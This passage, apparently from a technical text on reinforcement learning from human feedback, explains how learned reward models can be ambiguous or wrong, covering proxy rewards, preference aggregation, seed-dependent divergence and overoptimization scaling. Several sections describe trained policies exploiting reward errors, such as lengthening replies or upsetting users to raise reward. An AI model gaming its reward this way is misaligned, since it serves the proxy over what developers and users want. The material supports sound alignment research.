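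Pan and colleagues varied the policy network's size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. Larger networks often earned more proxy reward but less ground-truth reward. For four of the nine proxies, the change was sudden because the policy switched to a different strategy once the network passed a certain size. A developer who tested only small networks in the traffic simulation would have had little warning of the change. The proxy and ground-truth rewards were usually positively correlated, even when larger networks exploited the difference between them.

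These experiments used small networks in simulators, and the researchers chose both the proxies and the ground truths. Some of their choices are debatable. In the glucose simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the ground truth was the cost of treatment, from the viewpoint of a patient who could not afford much insulin. Larger networks reduced the health risk but spent more on insulin, and many patients would call that an improvement. Four of the nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew. The study shows that plausible proxies can fail when a policy becomes more capable, but it does not measure how often they fail in practice.

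The categories also fit language models. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to prioritise helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because those mattered most to the team. This is a misweighting, since both sets of instructions covered the same qualities but ranked them differently. The team knew about the mismatch and left it in place because training the model to refuse some requests would have required difficult design decisions.

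### Whether checkable tasks escape the problem

Mathematics and programming appear to avoid most of these difficulties. A program that checks answers takes little compute, returns results immediately and is consistent. But someone still has to write it, and faulty reasoning can still be rewarded if the final answer is correct. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, also point out that mathematics checkers sometimes misread answers and that faulty programs can pass unit tests, which cover only a limited set of cases.

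Tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that uses unit tests to check whether a model has fixed a fault in real code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, which it had selected because models often failed them. At least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Because of that selection, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the flawed problems found in the audit alone make up about 16% of it. OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, were broken.

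Both are evaluations, so these figures do not measure the error rate in any training set, but developers use the same kind of unit test to compute rewards. Suppose GRPO samples four programs, two of them correct, and a flawed test rejects one of the correct ones. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1.73 for the program that passed and −0.58 for each of the others, so training discourages the rejected correct program as much as the two faulty ones.

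Checkable tasks also make up only part of what people want from a language model. Ouyang and colleagues estimated that classification and question answering, which suit automatic scoring, accounted for about 18% of their customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming accounted for about 57%. These figures date from 2022, before coding agents became common, so the checkable share may have grown. Automatic checks are much cheaper and faster than human judgement, but developers still have to choose a measurable substitute for what they want.

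### Missed failures in physical tasks

A reward model for a physical task often has to judge success from camera images, even when the outcome is as simple as whether a book is on the shelf. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 114 methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* and tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. Annotators marked each moment of progress and each setback, such as a dropped object.

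None of the evaluators detected setbacks reliably. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best balance of hits and false alarms when it viewed a whole video in sequence. It caught 24% of the setbacks, and 74% of those it reported were real. In one video, a robot knocked over a shelf while putting books back on it. Of the nine evaluators whose scores the survey plots, five responded by lowering their scores, but two finished with higher scores than before the shelf fell.

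Mistakes that resemble success were especially hard to detect. General-purpose models detected many drops but barely responded when a robot put an object in the wrong place. The robot's movements look the same either way, so an evaluator has to compare the destination with the instruction. The evaluators also had no way to report that the camera had missed the decisive moment. When no view showed the task, most of the models that judged two images at a time still reported progress.

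A common test of these reward models makes the problem harder to see because it measures how closely their scores track elapsed time during successful attempts. A clock that ignores the video gets a perfect result but detects no setbacks. Elapsed time is a poor substitute for progress, even though the two usually increase together.

The evaluators did better at judging whole attempts. For three of them, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one in at least three quarters of cases, compared with less than half by chance. This makes them useful for choosing among finished attempts. But a policy trained on their moment-by-moment scores could still earn rewards for movements that achieve nothing.

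Liang and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not close these gaps, because larger models in the same series scored much like smaller ones. On a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed setbacks with false alarms, the versions of RynnValue with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters scored 0.235 and 0.236. The results for general-purpose models are less clear. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.354 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 0.122, but the two may also differ in training. The survey attributes part of the weakness to training data, which consist mostly of successful demonstrations and artificial failures. In a successful demonstration, time, movement and progress increase together, so a reward model can fit the data by tracking any of them.

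## What preference comparisons cannot determine

More recordings of failed attempts would help a robot's reward model distinguish progress from elapsed time. Other ambiguities remain no matter how many comparisons a developer collects, because different reward functions would produce exactly the same choices. Statisticians call such a reward non-identifiable. This is often harmless, since all the candidates may lead to the same policy, but it matters when conditions change after training or when the comparisons come from people who want different things.

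### A constant for every prompt

Because a Bradley–Terry model uses only score differences, the constant it leaves open can be different for every prompt. If x is the prompt and C(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt, then

σ([r(x, A) + C(x)] − [r(x, B) + C(x)]) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

Suppose that a reward model scores two replies to the panicking speaker at 1.2 and 0.4, and two soup recipes at 2.0 and 0. Adding 5 to the reply scores and subtracting 3 from the recipe scores gives 6.2 and 5.4 for the replies, and −1 and −3 for the recipes. The predicted preference probabilities are still 0.69 and 0.88, but the better recipe has gone from 0.8 above the better reply to 7.2 below it. Labellers compare only responses to the same prompt, so no number of comparisons could determine which set of scores is right.

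Adding C(x) to the reward does not change the results of the usual training methods, because every response to a prompt gains the same amount. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that the best policy under a KL penalty stays the same. The results of best-of-N selection and GRPO don't change either.

The constant C(x) matters when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example by keeping the top tenth of all responses for fine-tuning. It then affects which prompts remain in the data. *Poolwise* (2026) evaluates reward models for this kind of selection. In a check on 378 prompts, subtracting a separate offset for each prompt never changed the order of responses within a prompt. A benchmark that ranks responses one prompt at a time therefore cannot detect a bad C(x).

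C(x) can also matter in a conversation, where each reply influences the user's next message. If the trainer adds up the rewards from every turn and C(x) happens to be high for messages from upset users, the policy can get a higher total reward by upsetting users.

### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether such ambiguity matters. They treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward function into data. Unlimited data reveal f(R*), where R* is the ground-truth reward, but the learner may end up with any reward R′ that would have produced the same data. If g is whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy, the ambiguity is harmless when

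f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*).

The reward functions that still fit the comparisons can be described by the transformations that turn one into another. For comparisons of single responses, one such transformation adds a term C(x) that depends only on the prompt x. Tasks with several steps allow others, including potential shaping, which moves reward from one step to another.

For example, a robot can reach its goal directly or through a corridor, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor of 0.9. The direct route earns 1 immediately, while the corridor route earns 0 and then 1, which is worth 0.9. If the corridor's rewards were instead 9 and then −9, that route would still be worth 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9, so every comparison of complete routes would come out the same. This ambiguity is harmless because the robot takes the direct route under either set of rewards.

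The two versions stop being equivalent if the developer uses the learned reward with a discount factor of 0.8. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a similar example of such a change. Under the original rewards, the corridor is worth 0.8, so the direct route is still better. Under the altered rewards, it is worth 9 − 0.8 × 9 = 1.8, so the robot takes the corridor. Comparing parts of routes as well as complete ones would have exposed the difference, because the first step into the corridor has a reward of 0 in one version and 9 in the other.

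A new environment can also allow events that were impossible during training. Skalse and colleagues prove that preference comparisons do not constrain the reward for such events. Suppose labellers compare emails written by an assistant that can only produce drafts. No number of these comparisons would determine the reward for sending an email without permission, and that reward starts to matter once the developer connects the assistant to an outbox.

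### When comparisons hide the best policy

In robotics and games, labellers often compare short segments of behaviour. The standard model assumes that they prefer the segment with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) proves that even unlimited preferences that fit this model can fail to identify the best policy.

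One of their proofs compares a safe action, which earns 0, with a gamble that has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the best policy takes it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the best policy would refuse it. However, a labeller who always picks the higher partial return ranks winning first, safety second and losing last in both cases, so the comparisons fit both rewards equally well.

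This proof requires labels without noise. Mistakes would help to measure the gap between two rewards, because under the Bradley–Terry model their frequency depends on the size of that gap. A labeller would pick the safe outcome over a prize of 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and over a prize of 11 about once in 59,900. In principle, unlimited data would distinguish the two prizes, but a developer would need tens of thousands of comparisons of this one pair and would have to trust that human errors follow the formula exactly.

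Even noisy comparisons between segments of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to the reward for every step, which matters when an episode can end at different times. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 to the reward for each step raises the totals of two equal-length segments by the same amount, so it changes no comparison. But the robot now gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues found that the partial-return model performed catastrophically in such simulated grid tasks unless they added a workaround. A reward model that scores one complete chatbot reply avoids this problem, but an agent that decides when to stop working could run into it.

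Knox and colleagues propose that labellers instead judge decisions by regret, which is how far each action falls short of the best one available. In one of their examples, a car is speeding towards a wall but has not yet hit it, while another scrapes the wall as it escapes a crash. The first car has the higher partial return because only the second has touched the wall, but most people would probably prefer the second. They prove that unlimited preferences based on regret identify a reward with the same best policies as the true reward. In the gamble, a labeller judging by regret would approve of taking the risk for a prize of 11 even when the gamble lost.

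In an experiment where people compared routes in a simple delivery game, regret also predicted their choices better than partial return did. But the proof assumes that labellers can recognise a good decision, which is plausible for a delivery route and much less so for legal or medical work, where even experts often disagree.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

The ambiguities described so far arise even if one reward function explains everyone's choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when no single function does. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a labeller's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity or instructions.

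Suppose 60% of users value response A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. If users always pick the response they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model then scores A above B by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. However, B's average value is 0.4 × 10 = 4, while A's is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The comparisons would be the same if the minority valued B at 1,000 instead of 10.

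The paper describes a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which saves most users a little reading but can leave poorer students without the information they need to afford college.

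With more than two responses, the fitted reward ranks them by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons a response wins against the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to come up. To see the effect, add a response C that everyone considers slightly worse than B:

| Response | Value to 60% of users | Value to 40% of users | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
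|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 70% |
| C | −1 | 9 | 3.0 | 20% |

B now ranks first because it beats C every time, although 60% of users still prefer A to B. C ranks last even though its average value is five times that of A. Nobody has changed their mind about A or B, so the new order comes entirely from the developer's choice of what to compare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral human preference, because the result depends on how developers sample and fit the data. Labellers can also change the ranking by lying about their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A to B falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's share against C would fall to 40% and A would rank first again.

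The two-response example depends on users always choosing what they value more. If each user's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the majority would pick A only 73% of the time because their preference is weak, while the minority would almost always pick B. A would then win just 44% of comparisons, and the reward model would correctly favour B. But choice rates barely distinguish a strong preference from an even stronger one. If the majority valued A at 5 instead of 1, they would also almost always pick their favourite, and A would win about 60% of comparisons even though its average value would be 3, compared with 4 for B.

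Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted order matches the average when disagreement is spread in the same way around every response. They also prove that no method can recover the average in every case from comparisons alone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work showing that pairwise data may not even be enough to identify which groups exist. If half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if the halves rank them B, A, C and C, A, B. Asking people to rank all three at once would distinguish the two populations.

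Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on a dataset in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, or both, then tested them on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into producing harmful content. The model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

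The team also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response, with a wider range where labels conflict. Judging responses by the bottom of this range reduced the 25.1% to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This caution makes sense when the labels conflict over safety, but it could do harm in the admissions example, because information about the grant would also have a wide range of scores.

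### What regularisation and richer feedback can fix

Regularisation, such as a small penalty on the square of each score, produces a single answer, but it settles C(x) by convention without adding information. It would score the speaker's two replies 0.4 and −0.4 and the two recipes 1 and −1, even if both replies were excellent and both recipes inedible. It does not remove the Borda problem either, since the proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues already includes a penalty of this kind.

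Favoring simple reward functions can help more. Skalse and Abate argue informally that a learner that looks for a simple reward will probably find one close to the ground truth, as long as the ground truth is probably simple and the simple candidates that fit the data resemble one another. This argument may hold for a robot that has to reach a goal, but it is harder to defend for the quality of an essay.

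Richer feedback, such as the ratings, critiques and demonstrations listed in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), supplies information that comparisons lack. Ratings can determine C(x), because a labeller can rate both replies high and both recipes low. Fitting a reward to numerical ratings also recovers the average value across users, so B would score 4 and A would score 0.6.

Ratings show how strongly people prefer a response only if everyone uses the scale the same way. On a five-point scale, both groups might give their favourite 5 and the other response 1. The average rating would then be 3.4 for A and 2.6 for B, and the minority's stronger preference would again not show in the result.

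Demonstrations show what a person would do, but not always why. For example, a robot on a slippery floor might try to step right and be equally likely to land directly right or on either diagonal. One reward function gives 1 for each landing place, and another gives −1 for landing directly right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so watching an expert step right cannot distinguish them. On a dry floor, the robot always lands directly right, so the first function gives 1 and the second gives −1. This example follows one by Skalse and Abate, who prove that even a slight change in how the environment responds can expose disagreements this large. Comparisons of individual landings would distinguish the two functions.

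Combining sources therefore helps when each fills a gap that the other leaves. Skalse and colleagues prove this, but add that most sources leave similar gaps within one environment, and suggest collecting data from several environments. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combined comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stop signals in simulated tasks. In three grid worlds, the resulting policies scored between 95 and 100, where 100 is roughly the best possible. The learned rewards were still 0.38 to 0.52 away from the ground truth on a measure that is zero for equivalent rewards. Some of this distance reflects limited data, but the results show that a policy can do well without an accurate reward. The combined rewards also generally worked better when the team changed the environment. But with the same total amount of feedback, a single informative type often beat a mixture in the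 grid worlds.

Asking people to explain their preferences could reveal some of the context that comparisons leave out. If a labeller explains that reply A is warmer, the developer has grounds to reject a reward model that scores only length. If a student explains that their parents are paying, the developer learns why the student skipped the information about grants. More feedback can inform the developer's decisions, but the developer would still have to decide how much a small inconvenience to many students should count against a large loss to a few.

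## Why reward models that test alike diverge in training

Even unlimited comparisons would not fully determine a reward, and developers have only a limited number, drawn from a narrow range of responses. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can therefore do equally well on held-out comparisons and still disagree about the responses a policy writes later. A developer choosing between them by held-out accuracy cannot see this disagreement.

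### What under-specification means

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define the term for machine learning in general. A training pipeline takes data from a distribution P and returns one predictor f from a large class. The risk of f is its average loss on new data:

R(f) = average of loss(f(x), y) over new examples (x, y) from P.

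The pipeline is under-specified if it could return many different predictors whose risk is close to the lowest possible. This is harmless as long as new data come from P, but it causes trouble when the predictors behave differently on another distribution, because nothing in the pipeline favors one of them over the others. For a reward model, P is the distribution of training comparisons, and the other distribution is the policy's outputs during its own training.

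Suppose reply A to the panicking speaker is sympathetic and 60 words long, while reply B is unsympathetic and 40 words long. A reward model that gives 1 point for sympathy scores A 1 point above B. A reward model that gives 0.05 points per word does too, so the two have the same loss on this pair. But a 200-word reply with no sympathy gets 0 from the sympathy model and 10 from the length model, which gives A only 3.

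Suppose one reward model prefers the more sympathetic reply and another prefers the longer one. If more sympathetic replies are nearly always longer in the data, the two models might order only 2% of test pairs differently, so their accuracies could differ by at most 2 points. If the policy later writes replies whose length is unrelated to their sympathy, the models will disagree on about half of all pairs.

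The same example separates under-specification from three other problems:

| Problem | In the example | Would more comparisons of the same kind fix it? | Would retrained reward models disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | A labeller who prefers A clicks on B by mistake | Yes, mistakes average out | Less and less as the data grow |
| Misspecification | Labellers skim and pick the longer reply, but the developer wants sympathy | No | No, they would all score length |
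| Non-identifiability | Every score for this prompt could be 5 points higher | No, because comparisons use only differences | In their scores, but not in their rankings |
| Under-specification | Sympathetic replies are nearly always longer | Slowly at best, because few pairs separate sympathy from length | Yes, about long replies without sympathy |

Comparing a short, sympathetic reply with a long, cold one would quickly distinguish a model that rewards sympathy from one that rewards length. But it is hard to know in advance which comparisons to collect.

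D'Amour and colleagues contrast under-specification with what they call structural failure, which resembles the misspecification in the table. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis in those data, so the most accurate predictor would use it, and retraining would not remove the defect. To detect under-specification, D'Amour and colleagues retrain a model with a different random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial parameters. They then compare the versions on stress tests, whose inputs are designed to probe a particular behaviour. If the versions perform differently, rather than all getting worse by the same amount, the pipeline is under-specified.

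### Twenty-five reward models for each task

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues ran a test of this kind on reward models. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which controlled the initial parameters and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each of three tasks, again with different seeds. This produced 25 reward models for each task and size, or 225 in all.

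The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and summarising news stories without factual errors. The reward models for the news task learned from labels on whether one text supports another, not from preferences. Their held-out accuracy ranged from 86.7% to 91.3% depending on size, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.2 points. The table gives the results for the two preference tasks, including how often two reward models picked the same response out of 16.

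| Task | Parameters | Held-out accuracy, with standard deviation | Same choice, shared pretraining seed | Same choice, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Helpful dialogue | 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 62.0% | 40.6% |
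| Helpful dialogue | 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Reward models with different pretraining seeds had nearly the same accuracy but chose the same response only 39% to 45% of the time. Random choices would agree 6% of the time, so the reward models still had a lot in common. With just two responses to choose from, they agreed about 80% of the time.

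Reward models that choose different responses do little harm if the responses are about equally good, so the scores matter too. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, an average response scored 0.67. The best of 64 scored 2.88 under the reward model that picked it, 2.63 under reward models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 under those with other pretraining seeds. The improvement over an average response was therefore about 89% as large under reward models with the same seed and 76% as large under the others. Some shortfall is inevitable, because picking the highest of 64 scores favours responses that the scorer overrates. But the smaller shortfall with the same seed suggests that those reward models shared some of the scorer's errors.

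Larger models were more accurate but did not close this gap. At 220 million parameters, 80% of the improvement on Reddit summaries also appeared when reward models with other pretraining seeds scored them, compared with 74% at 770 million and 76% at 3 billion. Agreement between reward models with the same pretraining seed fell with size, so the fine-tuning seed mattered more in larger models. One plausible reason is that a larger network can fit the same comparisons in more ways.

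Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement between reward models. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five Reddit summaries per prompt from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, particularly when the KL penalty was weak. Some of this fall could be because the trained policy wrote very similar summaries, which are hard to rank. But that would not explain why reward models with different pretraining seeds agreed less than those with the same seed, because both groups ranked the same summaries.

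### How optimisation finds the disagreement

The divergence starts with a narrow set of training responses. In the helpful-dialogue data, for example, one 52-billion-parameter language model wrote every response. In such a set, features such as length, detail and sympathy tend to occur together, so a reward model can predict the labels about equally well from any one of them.

A reward model's choice of features depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to settle on some solutions over others that fit equally well. Pretraining probably matters so much because fine-tuning starts from features the network already computes. If pretraining has made response length easy to extract, a small change in the parameters is enough to make the model reward it. Two pretraining runs can make different features easy to use without changing held-out accuracy.

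During training, the policy changes its responses to raise the reward model's score. If the reward model scores longer responses higher, the policy writes longer responses whether or not they are more sympathetic. The reward model was accurate because longer responses tended to be more sympathetic, and this correlation no longer holds. The policy therefore moves towards responses on which equally accurate reward models disagree.

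Preference data also leaves open how reward should change beyond the lengths it covers. In the Reddit data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones. After reinforcement learning, summaries became much longer with every reward model examined, and they doubled in length when the policy was trained on the average of five reward models. If labellers prefer 60-word summaries to 40-word ones, their choices fit both a reward that rises steadily with length and one that peaks at 80 words, so they don't show how to score a 200-word summary.

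List format is a stranger case because the labels did not favour it. About 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the dialogue data contained lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly 50% with three of the five reward models. These three may have learned to reward something that lists often have, such as visible structure or coverage of several points. The other two did not produce the same increase, so the random seed probably affected how strongly each model rewarded lists.

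Disagreement between seeds does not expose faults that all the seeds share. In the news task, all the policies examined wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. This looks more like misspecification than under-specification, because a reward for factual consistency alone is easiest to earn by saying little. The increase in length on Reddit is harder to classify, because all the reward models shared it even though the comparisons did not require it.

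*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) identifies other features that reward models pick up. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times on each of two preference datasets, using a different but overlapping subset each time. Each comparison was in the training data for 20 runs and held out from the other five. The researchers then tested which features of a comparison explained the reward models' success on it.

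In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each response. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of the language models people usually liked. On comparisons they had not seen in training, the reward models did much worse when a person preferred a response from a less popular language model, and they relied too heavily on length and on whether the response complied with the request.

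Writer identity is partly a structural problem in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. It also predicts preferences in held-out PRISM data, so more data from the same 21 language models would not discourage a reward model from using it. But a policy could learn to imitate a popular language model's style without matching its quality.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and responses

Retraining shows whether reward models disagree, but not how often each is wrong. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured one reward model's errors on summaries unlike those in its training data. They translated the English posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between the reward model's confidence and its accuracy.

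| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Translating the responses lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 2.0 for translating the prompts. This difference matters because training changes the policy's responses, while the developer can keep the prompts the same. Even with completely random prompts, accuracy fell less than the team expected, which suggests that the reward model judged many summaries without much reference to the post.

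LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced random words in the responses. With a few edits, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With heavier edits, its confidence also collapsed, and its calibration became better than on the original text. A policy in training usually writes fluent text that differs only moderately from the training data, so it probably falls in the overconfident range. The evidence comes from only one older reward model, and machine translation or random edits could have changed which summary was better.

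A fall in one reward model's accuracy also does not show that its training was under-specified, because every model the same training could have produced might have failed in the same way. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, come closer to showing under-specification by training two types of reward model on the same comparisons. One was an ordinary reward model that outputs a score. The other was the implicit reward model from direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The implicit reward for a response is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed that response's probability.

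On held-out data from the training dataset, the ordinary reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of runs. On other datasets it was more accurate in 95%. The implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. The base models had 2 billion or 7 billion parameters, so such divergence is not confined to small T5 models. Held-out accuracy did not reveal the ordinary reward model's advantage under distribution shift. That advantage appeared in nearly every run, so the choice of method was less arbitrary than the choice of random seed.

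Smaller changes can do more damage. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the inputs to leading reward models in ways that preserved either their meaning or the correct ranking. Accuracy fell substantially, sometimes well below random guessing. Accuracy that low means the edits systematically reversed the scores, which noise alone would not do. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the benchmark's 28 transformations, which include converting the text to speech and back.

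### Whether larger reward models behave the same

The main objection to Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment is that its reward models had at most 3 billion parameters and little preference data. The dialogue reward models trained on only 22,000 examples. Today's reward models start from much stronger language models and often learn from more comparisons, so they might converge on the same features.

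Reward models trained repeatedly from one base model often get similar average scores. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained a reward model with five random seeds and found that its overall score on RewardBench 2 varied by about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score on a part of the benchmark that tests subtle preferences varied by 0.072, although a small number of prompts may explain some of that.

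*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports much larger disagreement between ten reward models built on Google's Gemma-2B language model. The variance of the ten scores for a single response averaged more than 4. However, the ten models shared one frozen network and differed only in their final layer, which was trained for half a pass through the data. Much of the disagreement may therefore be left over from random starting values, so the result is weak evidence about fully trained reward models.

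The evidence is stronger for the choice of base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used each model to score single-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships relatively high, while Llama-based ones favoured words about individual achievement. When one developer trained both kinds on the same preferences, the Gemma version's top answers were variations of "Love" and the Llama version's were variations of "Freedom".

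The team then trained its own reward models on both bases, Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. With around 100,000, it largely disappeared, which supports the objection that Eisenstein and colleagues used too little data. But reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

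Christian and colleagues also compared the word probabilities of the underlying language models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap between "Freedom" and "Love" appeared in all 21 pairings and generally grew with model size. This comparison involved no trained reward models, so it shows only that larger reward models would start further apart. One-word answers are also far from normal use, and Llama and Gemma differ in many more ways than models that differ only in their random seed.

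Small differences between reward models can lead to large differences between the policies trained with them. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) trained two policies on the same prompts in the same proportions, using separate reward models for safety, human values and general requests. A slight change to one of the three reward models changed the trained policy a great deal. A minor change to the training data also had a large effect, so some of the difference may have come from instability in reinforcement learning itself rather than from the reward model.

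The newer studies show that reward models built on larger networks can test alike and still diverge, and that more preference data reduces some of these differences. They do not repeat the full pretraining-seed experiment at today's scale, which would require pretraining a large language model several times. A developer can look for divergence with little compute by scoring the current policy's responses with reward models built on different base models. People should check the responses on which the reward models disagree. Scores that the models agree on can still be wrong, because reward models can share an error, as they did when they all rewarded longer summaries.

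## How accurate a reward must be to train a good policy

Every learned reward model has errors, so a developer needs to know how much error still allows training to produce a good policy. A more accurate reward model usually gives better results when the developer uses it to pick the best of a few responses. Accuracy is a much less reliable predictor in reinforcement learning, where the outcome also depends on which responses the errors affect, how widely the scores are spread and how far training moves the policy.

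### Where more optimisation starts to hurt

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy is increasingly optimised against an imperfect reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this "gold" model and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

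The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-N selection, the curve was

gold score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and is back to zero when d is 10. In general the peak is α²/4β, so halving β doubles it.

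A d of 5 means a KL divergence of 25, which best-of-N would reach only with about 200 billion samples. With a β of 0.1, a developer would therefore never see the decline. With a β of 0.3, the peak comes at about 43 samples:

| Responses sampled | KL divergence | d | Gold score if β = 0.1 | Gold score if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.46 | 0.83 |
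| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.84 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 0.16 |

These values of α and β are only illustrations, but Gao and colleagues tested the formula itself. They chose it using data for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed that it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The formula d(α − β log d) fitted the results for reinforcement learning. The policy had to move further in KL divergence to gain or lose the same amount, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It made the policy settle earlier, with much the same effect as stopping the run early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits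 methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

The experiment gives some support to the idea that a proxy's usefulness depends mainly on its accuracy. Proxies trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even large proxies were barely better than chance. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out data withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. But the conditions were favourable, because the gold model's labels had no noise, the gold model was built like the proxies, and the comparisons used responses from the policy itself.

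Simple random noise alone would not explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Then, on average, the gold score keeps rising half as fast as the proxy. Gao and colleagues conclude that a fall requires either a different kind of noise or errors that are not just noise.

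### Low average error and high regret

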